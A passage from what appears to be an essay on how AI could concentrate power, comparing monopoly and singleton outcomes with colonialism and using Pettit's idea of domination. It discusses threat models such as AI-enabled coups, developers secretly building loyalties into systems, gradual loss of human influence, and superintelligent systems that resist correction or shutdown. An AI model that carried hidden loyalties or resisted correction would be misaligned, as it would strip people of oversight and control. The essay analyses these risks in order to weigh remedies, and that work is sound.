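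A country could still reduce its dependence by keeping some ability to manage without AI. If its clerks, teachers and paper records could provide 30 of the 100, it would lose only 70. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about neglected skills matters here because the 30 would shrink each year that the country trained fewer people.

For many countries, the difference between a monopoly and a singleton is smaller than it appears in the table. If the only AI company answered to the US government, an American could sue it or vote for a government that would restrain it, but a Kenyan could do neither. Kenya might, however, find allies with some influence over the United States.

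### An owner that needs nobody

Slobodian stresses that colonial rulers relied on local soldiers, clerks, merchants and taxpayers. Their subjects could therefore resist by striking, boycotting foreign goods or refusing to pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that modern states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They fear that if a state got its income and security from AI, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

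Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on outside income such as oil revenue and tend to be more independent of their citizens. Norway shows that such independence isn't inevitable, although it was already a democracy when it found oil. The comparison is also incomplete because even an oil-rich ruler needs people to staff the police.

People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and a coup can fail when soldiers or officials refuse. If AI systems did their work, a few leaders could seize power without them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a particular leader, loyalties that a developer has secretly built in, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

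Even a technology company has depended on its staff. The employees who reportedly carried out Musk's order near Kherson could have refused, delayed it or warned someone. An AI system that ran the infrastructure by itself could carry out such an order without employees, or cut off a region because of a goal that nobody meant to give it.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a planned coup or any other single seizure of power. Each AI system might do what its user asked while the economy, the state and cultural life all came to need people less. They also doubt that the three would keep each other in check. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could support people with payments, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

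This possibility makes the third premise less important than it first appears. Societies could lose most of their influence to many competing AI systems, even if no single owner emerged. Unlike a colony, though, they would have no single party that could decide to give the influence back.

Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous cultures in North America to illustrate a milder outcome. Modern tools have helped many of these communities make more elaborate traditional art, spread their knowledge and build ties with each other. Yet they have little influence over the countries around them. Human cultures might similarly flourish while having little influence over a world run mostly by AI systems.

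The comparison suggests that settler colonialism is a closer parallel than colonial ports and railways. Historians such as Patrick Wolfe distinguish settler colonialism, in which the newcomers mainly wanted land, from colonial rule that depended on local labour. Where settlers didn't need local people's labour, those people had little bargaining power from refusing to work. An AI system might not need a society's labour, data or spending but still need its land and electricity for data centres. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outcompete people for such resources.

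An owner that wanted nothing from a society would have no reason to exploit it. Colonisers went abroad to get rich, but an AI system or its owner might already have everything it needed. It could leave people alone, or even protect them.

### Could one system protect diversity better than states do?

Independent states have a poor record of protecting different ways of life within their borders. The Zapatistas' main enemy was their own government, which they accused of using the Mexican army as an occupying force. Te reo Māori declined in New Zealand while the country governed itself. Having many independent states therefore does not guarantee that different ways of life can coexist, and some small societies might gain from a power that could restrain the states around them.

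Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. He adds that a superintelligent one could limit itself to a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. It could stop an army from entering an Indigenous village. It might also protect each community's land and let unhappy members move to another. The United Nations can't do these things reliably, because its strongest members can ignore it.

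Someone who cares about plural societies can't dismiss this argument just by pointing to the dangers of concentrated power, because wars between rival states destroy cultures as well as people.

The protector would still have to make difficult decisions about what counts as a community and who speaks for it, however. If village elders wanted to keep girls out of school and some of the girls wanted to go, it couldn't fully respect both. It might also preserve a culture as it was when protection began, even though plural societies have to be able to change. The flattening that *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* describes could happen here despite the best intentions, if the system turned an ongoing dispute about what it means to be Māori into a fixed database entry.

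That work offers "procedural standing" as a partial answer, meaning that people affected by a system can influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about it. A protector that accepted this would have to let people overrule its idea of what is good for them.

### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a deeper objection to relying on a protector's goodwill. He belongs to the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome. It holds that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

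Pettit told Mounk, in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, that American colonists had much the same complaint in the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, the tax they had protested against, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes, so the colonists still had a master.

The rival view is that people are free when nobody actually interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on this view, the slaves of a well-meaning master would have a good measure of freedom, which some people find deeply counterintuitive. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit objects to domination. One agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can interfere as it pleases, "with little or no difficulty or danger". On this account, having options isn't enough for freedom if someone else can take them away at will.

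The definition of domination includes how much a doorkeeper would lose by closing the door. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's earlier description of one who can do so "more or less without cost". The less an owner would lose by cutting a country off, the smaller the obstacle to doing it. By this standard, a singleton that didn't need its users could dominate them more completely than Microsoft or SpaceX can, even if it treated them better.

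Pettit mostly writes about individuals, but he also argues that peoples should be free from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. His test for individuals is whether they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ukraine's government, which publicly praised Musk after the reported shutdown, could hardly have passed a similar test for peoples.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) responds to Niko Kolodny, who disputes the importance that republicans such as Pettit give to domination in deciding what the state should do. Kolodny thinks much of what troubles them is better understood as an objection to being another person's inferior. If he is right, it matters who, if anyone, controls the AI. A system that served one company's chief executive would make everyone else that person's inferior, but it's less clear that a machine with no person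 in charge would make people inferior to anyone.

Relying on a kind owner is also risky in practice, whether or not Pettit is right, because the owner could change its mind or lose control to someone worse. If the chance of this were only 1% a year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century would be about 63%, and with a singleton there might be no recovery.

Pettit accepts some concentrated power. A state strong enough to protect people from each other is also strong enough to dominate them, so he argues that citizens must control it. A democratic world republic might therefore be a singleton without dominating its citizens, as long as they really could control it.

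In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that people could control a superintelligent system in this way. Rost assesses such a system, with authority over a limited area, against six conditions that political theorists and AI safety researchers expect a governing institution to meet, and finds structural failures on four. Better design might stop the system's authority from expanding and keep institutions working under stress. Rost thinks the other two problems need new political theory. People couldn't follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and they couldn't contest its power effectively while it remained far more capable than they were.

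Most citizens can't judge a central bank's interest-rate decision, but a parliament can hire other economists to check it. A superintelligent system might have no equally capable critics. Rost also finds that protections which normally work separately, such as accountability and the power to shut an institution down, start to fail together because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the institution.

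People could use other AI systems as critics of the main one, provided it didn't control them. Rost acknowledges research showing that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, but a singleton might not allow any independent critics. Rival systems therefore give people independent advice as well as an alternative they can switch to.

Good results wouldn't settle this question either. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of assuming that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if people can override an AI system but never do, they may be satisfied, or the system may have shaped what they want, and they can't tell which from the system's obedience. The same uncertainty arises with what Emerson calls "cost reduction", in which people change their values so that meeting a powerful party's demands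 is less painful.

### Which remedies survive?

Leaving an AI provider is the most useful remedy while there are rivals to switch to. Under a monopoly, leaving means falling back on older models, human skills and paper, which may be enough to keep a hospital open but not to run a modern economy. A single dominant AI system might let people move between communities, but they would still be within its reach.

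Downloadable models protect people in a similar way, although a copy gradually falls behind if developers stop releasing new ones. They also make dangerous abilities available to anyone, including people who would use them to attack the societies the models are supposed to protect. They would be a weak defence against an existing singleton, which by definition could stop anyone from using them to build a serious threat. They would mainly be useful for preventing a singleton from forming, because they would make a decisive lead harder to achieve.

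Shared ownership looks less useful against today's companies, since governments used SWIFT for their own purposes even though thousands of banks owned it. It becomes more important if power ends up in one place, because it doesn't depend on having another system to switch to. It would then be the difference between a world republic and a world dictatorship. But the owners' votes would have to control the system in practice, and a country like Lesotho, with one vote among nearly two hundred, would need further protection.

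Binding rules need someone who can enforce them. A court can enforce them against a company, and perhaps against a monopoly if the monopoly's home government cooperates. With a singleton, the restraint would have to be built into the system itself. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Rost adds that shutting it down must require only abilities that the people in charge have. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a system capable enough to resist.

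*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends acting while developers still answer to others. It proposes that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI to seize power, check systems for hidden loyalties and give several parties access to the most powerful capabilities. These measures would make a sole owner less likely, and they can be taken without knowing whether a singleton is coming.

They would do less about a gradual loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for dealing with that. They suggest first measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much widely read or watched material people still produce. A government could also count the public services that would keep running if AI became unavailable.
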